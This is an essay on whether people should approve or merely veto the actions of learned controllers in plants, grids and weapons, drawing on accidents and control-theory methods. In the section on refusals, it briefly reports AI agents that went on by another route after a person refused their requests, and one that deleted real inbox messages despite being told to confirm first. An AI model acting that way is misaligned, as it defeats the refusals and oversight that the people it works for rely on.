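People, not a computer, decided to start the equipment involved in the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, and they ran it by hand. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion and published its report in 2007.

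The crew was restarting a tower about 170 feet tall that separates light hydrocarbons from heavier ones. An instrument measured the liquid level at the bottom but could not register anything above about ten feet. The written procedure called for a level around the middle of the instrument's range. Operators usually filled the tower further, because too little liquid could damage the furnace that heated it, and in most starts over the previous five years the level had risen above that range. On the night of the 22nd, the first high-level alarm sounded as the crew filled the tower past it, but a second alarm that should have followed did not sound.

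The day crew resumed shortly before ten in the morning. For about three hours they pumped liquid in while the valve that should have drained it from the bottom stayed closed. The level reading fell slowly because the instrument was completely submerged and the liquid was getting lighter as it warmed. Shortly after one o'clock the instrument showed just under 8 feet, while the real level was about 158 feet.

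Liquid then spilled over the top of the tower and into the pipe that led from it. The pressure opened the relief valves, and the liquid ran to an old drum with a stack open to the air. It shot out of the stack, and the vapour reached a pickup truck with its engine running. Fifteen people died, all of them in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close by for contractors working on other equipment. Another 180 were injured.

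BP had several chances to refuse this start. Supervisors knew before it began of problems with the level instrument and a pressure valve. At a meeting that morning, managers understood that the tower would not be started, because the tanks that received its product were nearly full, but nobody told the crew. The supervisor with the most experience of the unit left during the morning for a family emergency, and BP did not replace him. The operator at the control board had worked twelve-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

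A rested operator with a better supervisor might have caught the error. But the plant's flow meters already measured what went into the tower and what came out. Subtracting one from the other would have shown that the tower was filling, regardless of the level instrument's reading. The control system displayed the two flows on different screens and did not calculate the difference. The tower also had no automatic device to cut the feed at a high level. Such a device would have worked even if nobody had noticed the problem.

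The Texas City accident shows that putting a person in charge of the start does not replace a working permissive or a second way to measure the critical variable. It provides little evidence about whether people or learned controllers run start-ups better, since a learned controller that read the same level instrument would probably have kept pumping too.

### Explanations and independent information

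When people miss errors because a controller's reasons are hidden, having the controller explain itself may not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check. Hossain and colleagues conclude from earlier research that explanations encourage overreliance unless they make checking easier.

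A fluent explanation can make matters worse by giving the operator false reassurance. If the controller reports that "the furnace is purged and the pressure is normal" but takes both facts from a faulty sensor, the explanation only repeats the sensor's error. An explanation helps if the operator can check it against another source. For example, if the controller's reason for starting is that the tower is a third full, she can compare that with the flow meters.

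*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* identifies another problem with showing people the machine's recommendation. They start assessing whether the case matches the recommendation instead of assessing the case itself, and this shifts how much evidence they think is enough. A control room could avoid some of this by having the operator record her own view of the plant's condition before she sees the controller's request.

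A reviewer catches more unsafe requests when her information is independent of the interlocks'. Suppose a set of interlocks blocks 90% of unsafe requests and a reviewer would stop 70% of them. If their misses are independent, 3% get through. But if she reads the same sensors as the interlocks, the only unsafe requests that reach her are those for which the sensors look fine. She will approve nearly all of these, so close to 10% get through. Shared faults can defeat an interlock and a reviewer together, as they defeated both breakers at Salem. *Systems with Human Monitors* models a person and an automatic monitor as two detectors with partly shared noise, and reports that the best alarm setting for the monitor alone is not the best setting for the pair.

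When a controller's strategy is hard to understand, an approver should spend little effort guessing the reasons for its request to start. She can check the state of the plant with instruments the controller does not use, or send someone to look. She can compare the request with a forecast from a separate model, ideally not the simulator that trained the controller, because the controller would share that simulator's mistakes. She can also confirm that the controller is still the version engineers tested, and that the tests covered conditions like today's.

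The linked screen in Hossain's study follows the same principle. Its evidence came from a monitor that recorded the agent's actions and did not use the agent's own account of them. But the screen did no better than the plain log on requests whose danger arose through several intermediate steps; 7 of 30 were approved with each. When the researchers tested the monitor separately, it missed about one violation in nine, and a reviewer who relies on its summary would have no warning of those.

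### Green and Elish against human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee governments' use of algorithms. It argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that could not defend an unreliable algorithm on its merits can defend it by pointing to the official who has the last word. In effect, the agency assumes a detection rate of nearly 100%, never measures it, and tolerates a higher rate of unsafe requests as a result. If a plant's owner replaces a controller that made 10 unsafe requests per 1,000 with one that makes 50, because an operator now approves each request, a detection rate of 70% leaves 15 unsafe starts per 1,000 requests, which is more than the older controller would have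 caused with no reviewer.

The person who approves a start may be blamed if it goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. She argues that the operator protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame when a system fails, even if the operator had little control over what it did. Three Mile Island is one of her examples. BP provided another two months after the Texas City explosion, when its interim report emphasized mistakes by the operators and their supervisors, and the company announced that it would discipline some of them. The Chemical Safety Board later found failures at every level of the company, including budget cuts and years of poor maintenance.

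Neither author shows that approval never works, and both would probably accept the start button on a burner, where the operator can see what she is starting. Their criticism is strongest when decisions are opaque and frequent, as they often would be with a learned controller. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) favour human oversight but concede much of this criticism in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They warn that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the means to do so. By their definition, oversight must make harm less likely or less severe, so a signature alone cannot qualify.

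Green's own proposal supports this, because it would require agencies to show evidence that people can do the oversight before relying on it. An approval designed to meet that requirement is the best answer to both critics.

### Designing an approval that works

Adding a second approver helps less than one might hope. Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran experiments for NASA that compared one-person and two-person crews working with automated aids. The results, which she and her colleagues published in 2000, showed that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Two people looking at the same screen are not independent, so a second check is worth more if it uses different evidence. For example, a technician in the plant can read a gauge and report the number before hearing what the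 control room expects.

Too many requests also wear reviewers down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) assumes that people perform worse as their workload rises, and works out which cases an automatic system should refer to them. The system should rank cases by how much human review would reduce the expected loss, and refer those at the top.

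Designers need some way to decide which starts require a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Rules block the most dangerous actions, allow the harmless ones and leave the rest to a person. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for nuclear control rooms, where software would require human approval once its estimate of the risk passes a threshold. But a language model produces part of that estimate. If the model underestimates a risk and the estimate stays below the threshold, the operator receives no request, so a fixed list of hazardous starts that always need approval seems safer.

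Reducing the number of requests is not enough by itself, though. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model handled the harmless-looking actions and left people to decide on 10, including all seven excessive ones. They approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% among people who decided on all 18 actions. A third group set rules in advance, received about 11 requests on average and approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them. Assignment to that group was not fully random. Eighteen decisions are also unlikely to exhaust anyone, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from fewer requests when the alternative is hundreds. The results suggest that people may scrutinize a request less when they believe something else has already filtered it.

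A refusal must also prevent the action. An engineer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then continued by another route. Yan mentions a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox. In both cases, the agent could act without approval. A hardwired permissive like those on boilers would make the operator's refusal binding, because the fuel valve cannot open without her signal.

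The effort of refusing also matters. Beck and colleagues asked some participants to supply the right value whenever they rejected the AI's figure, and these people rejected fewer. Their overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also made fewer needless corrections, but in a hazardous start, missing an error has very different consequences from making a needless correction. A plant that lets reviewers approve with one click but requires a written justification to refuse discourages refusal. It could reverse that by having the approver enter the two flow readings herself and letting anyone refuse without giving a reason. Managers would then have to accept more needless refusals, which takes some discipline when seven of every eight refusals are mistaken. An operator who is marked down for each mistake at her next appraisal does not really have the power to refuse.

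The last element is to measure how reliably people catch unsafe start requests, which the plants in these accidents never did. Airports test their screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener reacts. A control room could insert unsafe start requests in the same way, provided that the test requests cannot reach the equipment. Wolfe's group found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped searchers stay alert when targets became rare again, so the tests may also improve detection. At AI companies, automatic monitors now do most of the reviewing of AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly recommends that these companies report how reliably human reviewers catch the problems that the monitors miss.

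Estimating how reliably an operator catches faults takes more tests than one might expect. An operator who catches all 20 test faults could still have a true detection rate as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A plant that starts once a month would have to turn most of its starts into tests for well over a year to collect 20 results, so its operators would have to do most of the tests in a simulator, where they know that a missed fault can't cause an explosion.

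## Supervision with a veto, and the choice between the two designs

Requiring approval delays each start, because a person has to look at it first. The main alternative is the human-on-the-loop design, in which the controller can start the process itself and a supervisor has a veto, the power to stop it.

### The time a veto needs

An override takes time and knowledge, as McDermid pointed out. The supervisor also needs a means of intervening, such as a radio link or a switch, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on human control of weapons and civilian robots. She must have time to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do, and act before the process causes harm. The available time starts at the first sign she could detect, and it must also cover the equipment's response,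 such as the ten seconds a valve might need to close.

Suppose a learned controller starts filling a vessel that is already nearly full, and the vessel will overflow 90 seconds after an alarm sounds. The supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice the alarm among several others, 45 to work out which vessel is filling and why, and 15 to decide that stopping the pump is safe. Giving the command and waiting for the pump to stop takes another 15 seconds. The flow therefore stops after 95 seconds, five seconds after the vessel overflows. The supervisor made no mistake, and the alarm and stop button both worked.

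Saving five seconds would be easy but not enough, because response times vary. If supervisors' response times are normally distributed with an average of 80 seconds and a standard deviation of 20 seconds, about 31% of responses take longer than 90 seconds. To reduce late responses to 1%, the average would have to fall to about 43 seconds.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives a rough rule for responding to failures in industrial plants. An operator can shut a process down by hand if she has several minutes to work out what is happening, but the response has to be automatic if a failure does its damage within seconds. Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build a process if the consequences of failure are unacceptable and no reliable automatic response exists.

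Stopping a process that is already running can be dangerous, as it would be for McDermid's driverless car or ship, so the veto is better placed before the start. For weapons, the ICRC suggests designs that always alert the operator and leave enough time to intervene before an attack. A plant could similarly run a countdown before each hazardous start. But if there is time for a countdown long enough for a slow supervisor, there is usually time to wait for her approval, and requiring approval would protect the plant even if she never heard the alert.

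### One supervisor, many plants

Supervision is attractive partly because one person can watch several plants. Suppose each plant calls her once every two hours and each call takes ten minutes, on average. A plant then takes up one twelfth of her time, so six plants take half of it and twelve take all of it.

If calls arrive at random and handling times vary at random, a simple queue model gives a mean wait of 10 × ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes, where ρ is the share of her time that calls take up. The mean wait is 10 minutes with six plants (ρ = 1/2) and 50 minutes with ten (ρ = 5/6). It grows this much because calls sometimes come in bunches, and with ten plants she has little free time to clear the backlog.

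The model overestimates the waits in one respect, because it allows a plant that is already waiting to keep making new calls. If each plant makes only one call at a time, the mean waits fall to about 5 and 13 minutes. The model also assumes that the plants call independently, which could underestimate the waits. A storm could make all ten call at once, and so could a flaw in a learned controller that the owner has installed at every site.

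A long queue mainly delays starts in an approval design, but in a veto design it lets more unsafe starts through. Suppose a supervisor stops 70% of the unsafe starts she looks at. If six plants must wait for her approval, she still stops 70%, but the plants start later. If each plant instead goes ahead unless she picks up its call within 90 seconds, and she still has to deal with the calls she missed, then in the simple model she reaches about 54% of calls in time and stops about 38% of unsafe starts. With ten plants, she reaches 19% in time and stops about 13%. In practice, a long queue would also tempt her to approve requests without looking, so the approval design would lose some of its protection too.

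### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that people are badly suited to watching and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Engineers therefore need alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If a tank leaks slowly,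 the controller opens the feed valve a little further each hour, and the level looks normal until the valve is fully open.

Taking over is hard because skill fades without practice. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overcorrects and makes it oscillate. After a long period of watching, the experienced operator may handle the plant like a novice. She is also likely to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, and she starts without an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran processes by hand used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who has to act quickly has no time to do this.

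In 1983 many supervisors were former manual operators, and Bainbridge reported concern that later generations would not have their skills. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual, which must have kept them in practice.

Bainbridge's argument about checking a computer's decisions is the most troubling part of her paper for learned controllers. If engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The supervisor could follow the decisions if engineers made the computer use methods and a pace that suit a person, even if that made it less efficient. Doing this with a learned controller would mean giving up much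 of the reason for using one.

Bainbridge mainly recommended that operators practise, either by running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or by using a simulator. She noted that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene so rarely. Owners who automated to save on staff are unlikely to want to spend more on training.

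### Does more automation make recovery worse?

Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and cases she knew, and later researchers tried to measure the effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call the expected pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. As automation does more, people are expected to perform better while it works and worse when it fails.

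In 2014 several of them combined 18 experiments to test this. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation by how much each did, and calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of people's performance, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after the automation had broken down, which nine of the experiments measured. More automation also tended to leave people less aware of what was going on.

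The loss after a breakdown was much steeper, at −0.90, in experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses the action. There were few such experiments, but the result matters for both designs because the controller has already chosen the action, whether a person approves its proposal or can only veto it. By contrast, an operator who decides for herself that the plant needs steam and then presses start has chosen the action herself.

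Most of these experiments tested students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and did not find the trade-off. They concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". They also argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should not expect results from one to predict results from the other.

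Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator study had tested a failure in the plant, not in the automation. A valve failed, while the automation, which helped operators carry out test procedures, kept working. More help from a working system might well make it easier to deal with a stuck valve. They also suspected that eight crews in each condition were too few to show a difference, and noted that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack pattern. Their point about the valve is strong, because a supervisor needs her veto most when the controller itself is wrong. But they accept that nobody has settled whether the effect holds for professionals in real control rooms.

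Results from other nuclear studies are mixed. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures gave good performance with less mental workload, but lowered operators' awareness of the situation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that displays showing what the automation was doing helped people work with automated components. A further experiment did not find this benefit for automation that carried out whole procedures, which is closer to what a learned controller would do.

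### The Patriot losses

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the losses to a mix of human and machine failures. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that three aircrew died, and that a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Patriots also shot down about nine Iraqi missiles, so two of their roughly eleven targets were friendly aircraft. This matches the 18% of engagements that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory described as an unacceptable rate of friendly fire.

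A Patriot crew can order each shot or set the system to fire by itself unless they stop it. The two losses seem to have involved different modes. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how, on 22 March, the crew mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. In April, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a false missile track appeared and the crew's commander ordered the launchers made ready. The crew meant only to make firing possible, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready, so the order amounted to a command to fire.

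There were reasons to use automatic mode. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of six to seven minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and three to four minutes for another. They also estimate that failing to fire at a missile could kill thousands of people, whereas shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. Anyone who accepts those figures will set the system to fire readily.

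The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, thought Patriot relied too much on automation. MIT Technology Review quotes its conclusion that the "operating protocol was largely automatic". SpaceNews reports that the board wanted crews to have a greater role in choosing targets, and that it also blamed poor identification equipment and the inability to combine data from different sensors. The Army had trained Patriot officers for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and it admitted in a briefing that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft "have atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* recounts that the general then in charge of the Army's air defence branch worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation".

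*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the Army bought and developed the software. It argues that the contractors who wrote it were too far removed from the soldiers who used it, and that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction. The Tornado case gives this view some support. The crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision themselves, with wrong information and very little time, so giving crews a greater role would have helped only if they had also had a better way to identify aircraft.

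### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before emergency action, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The driver received an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

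Nobody can use a veto in 0.2 seconds, but the board judged that an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time to avoid the crash. The driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and she looked up only about a second before the impact. The board named her inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber for doing too little about supervisors' known tendency to stop paying attention. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

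Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was clearly negligent, but Uber had given her a job in which lapses of attention were predictable and had set up the car so that it warned her too late. An alert at the first detection would have given her over five seconds to react, but alerting that early would also have caused many false alarms.

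The evidence on people who use partial automation in their own cars is less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies, but not all, found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on.

### Three positions on critical infrastructure

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published advice for the owners of power grids, waterworks and similar systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) covers operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment. It advises owners to "Limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". Its advice on large language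 models (LLMs) is firmer. Because these models can produce false answers that sound plausible, "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The agencies are mainly concerned that when AI acts directly on controls, problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They also expect operators who take part in decisions to catch errors and stay in practice for emergencies. They want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

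The advice from CISA and its partner agencies is not binding, and it is less strict than Utility Dive's report of it. The agencies wrote "limit", whereas Utility Dive reported that AI should "never take potentially dangerous actions without human oversight". Where AI changes the control logic itself, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person has to step in, so that person would not have to approve every action.

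Nuclear power stations in the United States seem to be at least as cautious in practice. For example, the owner of Diablo Canyon in California introduced a generative AI tool to search the plant's large archive of technical documents, a job that does not involve controlling equipment.

Advocates of supervised autonomy reply that approval is often too slow, too expensive or impossible. Electrical failures can spread faster than anyone can read a request. Messages may also take too long to reach remote sites, and the ICRC notes that engineers often use supervisory control in space and deep under the sea for this reason. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover that needed approval for every movement would spend most of its day waiting. But a command to stop is delayed too, so the rover depends mostly on limits engineers set beforehand.

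Supervising several plants from one control room would also cut staffing costs. Filling one seat around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness. Ten small plants with their own operators would need over 40 people, while one shared control room could in theory manage with five. The savings appeal to companies that want to put small reactors in remote towns, if regulators let them run several from one place. But the savings come from giving each supervisor more plants, which also makes her veto arrive late.

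Sharma and Pursiainen hold a third position, that an operator of infrastructure should use several modes of control at once and switch between them. In choosing a mode, they consider the operator's mental workload as well as speed and the consequences of an error. They would automate split-second actions, rely on a supervisor's veto during steady operation, and require approval to restore service. In a crisis, they want people to set the goals and limits, because learned systems cope badly with situations unlike their training, though they concede that stress and overload also impair people's judgement. Others who favour matching the mode to the action put more weight on whether people can reverse the action.

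### The positions tested on a power grid

Three actions on a power grid show where these positions differ. Grid operators already carry out all three, mostly without AI.

The first is load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. Generation has to match demand continuously. If large power stations fail, the frequency of the supply falls, and if it falls far enough, other generators disconnect to avoid damage and the whole grid may collapse. Relays therefore disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency falls to set levels. In Britain on 9 August 2019, a lightning strike and the loss of several generators brought the frequency down to the first of these levels in just over a minute. The relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, all of whom had power again within about 45 minutes.

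Slower emergencies give people time to act. In Texas in February 2021, generators could have begun to disconnect if the frequency had stayed below a certain level for nine minutes. Operators ordered large power cuts, and the frequency recovered in a little over four minutes. In Ohio on 14 August 2003, operators had much longer, but their alarm software had failed without warning and they did not realise how many lines they were losing. Twenty years earlier, Bainbridge had asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working. Investigators concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the blackout, which affected about 50 million people.

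Reclosing a line means switching it back on after a fault. When lightning or a branch causes a short circuit on an overhead line, a breaker cuts the power. Most of these faults clear by themselves, so automatic equipment usually closes the breaker again, often within a few seconds. But if the line has fallen, this puts power back into a wire that may be lying on dry grass or across a car. Grid companies therefore switch automatic reclosing off while crews are working on a line, and some also do so when the fire risk is high. After bushfires killed 173 people in the Australian state of Victoria in February 2009, a royal commission recommended disabling automatic reclosing on certain rural lines during the most dangerous weeks of each fire season.

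Restarting a grid after a blackout is far slower. Engineers start a few power stations that need no outside supply, connect them to sections of the grid, and reconnect customers in blocks while keeping generation and demand balanced. A mistake can damage equipment or bring the grid down again. Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power within seconds on 28 April 2025, and Spain took until the early hours of the next day to restore its transmission network.

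| Action | If a person must approve it | If a person can veto it | If the mode depends on time, consequence and reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shedding load as frequency collapses | The grid may collapse before anyone answers | The veto comes too late | Automatic, with people choosing beforehand which customers to protect |
| Reclosing a line | Long power cuts after harmless faults | The veto usually comes too late | Automatic in ordinary weather, with approval when crews are at work or the fire risk is high |
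| Restarting after a blackout | Adds minutes to a job that takes hours | Workable, but saves little time | Approval of each major step |

The approval position is compatible with automatic load shedding, because the agencies' advice is about AI and the relays are simple devices with fixed settings. A grid company can follow the advice by keeping the relays and not letting learned controllers operate them. The company would lose something only if a learned controller could shed load better, for example by cutting off fewer people, and it would need good evidence of that before replacing relays that it can test.

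The argument from speed is right about load shedding, but it supports automation without a veto. During a restart, the supervisor has enough time to veto the start, so she also has enough time to approve it. A veto is more useful when a response can wait a few minutes and people can easily undo a wrong action, as when a controller adjusts the voltage in normal operation. It is much weaker protection for a hazardous start, where a single missed veto can kill people.

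Matching the mode to the action works best on all three, as long as the company considers the available time first. If it looked only at consequence and reversibility, it would require approval for load shedding, because a power cut can kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home. But waiting for approval could black out the whole region, including that person's home.

This approach also needs someone to keep the classification up to date, because an action that is safe to automate in the morning may need approval by the afternoon if the wind rises. The company shouldn't leave that judgement to the learned controller, for the same reason that a model's own risk estimate shouldn't decide which starts need approval. A written rule based on weather station readings can instead switch reclosing from automatic to manual.

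## Limits that hold when the controller is not understood

Engineers can keep a process safe without understanding its controller if they know how fast the process can get worse and how quickly a simpler backup can bring it back to safety. These two facts let them calculate the safe envelope, the set of states from which the plant can still reach a safe state. In runtime assurance, an independent monitor overrides the controller before the process leaves that envelope. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) already overrides human pilots in this way. Its decision depends on how hard the aircraft can pull up, regardless of why the pilot is flying at the ground.

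### A simple backup and a rule for switching

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex design, which engineers first used to try out new control software on dangerous equipment. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) apply it to neural networks in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. The learned controller normally runs the plant. A simple backup controller, which engineers can analyse by ordinary methods, can bring the plant to a safe state. A monitor repeatedly checks the plant's condition and switches to the backup when the plant nears the edge of the range of conditions that the backup can handle. The monitor can switch back once the plant is well inside that range again. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the controllers from alternating rapidly.

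The backup doesn't have to be good at the learned controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the design separates capability from authority, so the two controllers need not do the same things. A backup for a chemical reactor might only shut off the heat and turn on the cooling. A backup for an aircraft has to do more. In 2001 Lui Sha, one of the inventors of Simplex, pointed to the Boeing 777, whose new flight-control software had a backup based on the older control laws of the 747.

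Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a small rover and on a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. The pendulum's safe region depends on both its angle and its speed, because the backup can save a pole that leans slightly and is still, but perhaps not one that leans as far and is falling fast. To find the region, engineers look for an energy-like quantity that the backup always reduces, so that a pole starting below a certain value stays below it. If the model of the pendulum is right, the region found this way is no larger than the real one, and any error reduces performance but not safety. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for such equations, so the team set simpler limits, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles.

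The backup prevented failures on both machines, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it would do so at a large plant. The team ran the learned controller and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one chip, which saves space and weight on a robot. A power station has room to run them on separate hardware, so that one faulty chip cannot disable both.

### When the monitor has to switch

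Suppose a learned controller heats a vessel that must not exceed 350 °C. With the heater at full power, the temperature rises by 2 °C a second. The backup cooling takes 15 seconds to stop the rise, and the thermometer may read up to 3 °C too low. The temperature could climb another 30 °C after the monitor switches, so the vessel must be no hotter than 320 °C at that moment. Allowing for the thermometer, the monitor must switch when the reading reaches 317 °C:

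350 − (2 × 15) − 3 = 317

The 15 seconds have to cover the whole delay. If the monitor takes a reading only every five seconds, the temperature could pass the threshold just after one reading and rise 10 °C before the next, so the threshold would have to drop to 307 °C.

The calculation assumes that the learned controller may command full power at the worst moment, so it holds even if nobody understands how the controller works. The threshold reduces the operating range. If the process works best at 330 °C, the controller can never bring it to that temperature, however good the controller is. Cooling that acts in five seconds would raise the threshold to 337 °C. Alternatively, a device that held the heater to half power above 300 °C would halve the fastest possible temperature rise and raise the threshold to 332 °C. Either change might increase the plant's output more than a better network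 would.

### Adjusting a command instead of replacing the controller

A Simplex monitor takes control away from the learned controller all at once, while a safety filter leaves that controller in charge and changes its commands only as much as safety requires. Engineers often build these filters from control barrier functions.

They first choose a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter accepts a command only if

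dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where dh/dt is how fast h changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The function h is a control barrier function if some available command satisfies this inequality at every state in the safe set. At the edge, where h is zero, the inequality forbids any command that would make h fall further.

For the vessel, h could be 350 − T, where T is the temperature, and α(h) could be 0.1h. The temperature may then rise by at most 0.1 × (350 − T) degrees a second. At 330 °C this allows the full 2 °C a second, so the filter changes nothing. At 340 °C it allows 1 °C a second, and at 349 °C only 0.1. The gap to 350 °C shrinks by at most about a tenth each second, so it never reaches zero. To account for thermometer error, engineers would replace 350 with 347. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026)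 describes more general versions that tighten the limit to cover the worst state consistent with the measurements.

This filter lets the vessel run far closer to its limit than the 317 °C rule did, but only because it assumes that the heater responds at once. With a 15-second delay, a correction at 340 °C could come too late. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes a related problem with systems in which a command changes acceleration and affects position only later. The simple inequality isn't enough for these systems, so engineers need a barrier that also accounts for speed.

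Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe a practical drawback of each method in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Filters can chatter, switching their corrections on and off rapidly, while Simplex gives the learned controller only as much freedom as engineers can certify for the backup. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) adds that standard filters can act abruptly, which is a particular problem when an obstacle has only just come within sensor range.

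A filter can adjust little in a start command, because even a slightly open fuel valve lets gas into the furnace. The filter can only pass or refuse the command, as a permissive does.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

In formal verification, engineers specify a set of inputs to the learned controller and a property that its outputs must have, and a software tool tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output with that property. For a burner, the property might be that the network never commands the fuel valve to open while the airflow reading is below a quarter of full flow. A tool can prove this even if nobody knows what the network's weights mean. If the property is false, the tool may find a counterexample, which is a set of low-airflow readings for which the network would open the valve.

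The basic method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a neuron computes 2a − b, and a and b each lie between 0 and 1, the result lies between −1 and 2. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range that contains every possible output. But the range is often too wide, because the method treats related numbers as independent. If two neurons both output the same number x, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method gives a range from −1 to 1. Tools therefore split the input ranges into smaller pieces and check each one. Halving the range of each of the DIII-D fusion controller's 132 inputs once would give 2¹³² pieces, a number with 40 digits. Good tools choose their splits much more carefully, but the worst cases are still extremely slow.

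An annual competition shows what sizes of neural network researchers are trying to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same range. The largest was an image classifier, tested on whether changes to a picture's pixels could alter its label. Networks for control problems were much smaller, with 275 parameters for a test of a drone controller's stability and 13,000 for aircraft collision avoidance. Tools can run out of time, so a network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any tool proved anything about it.

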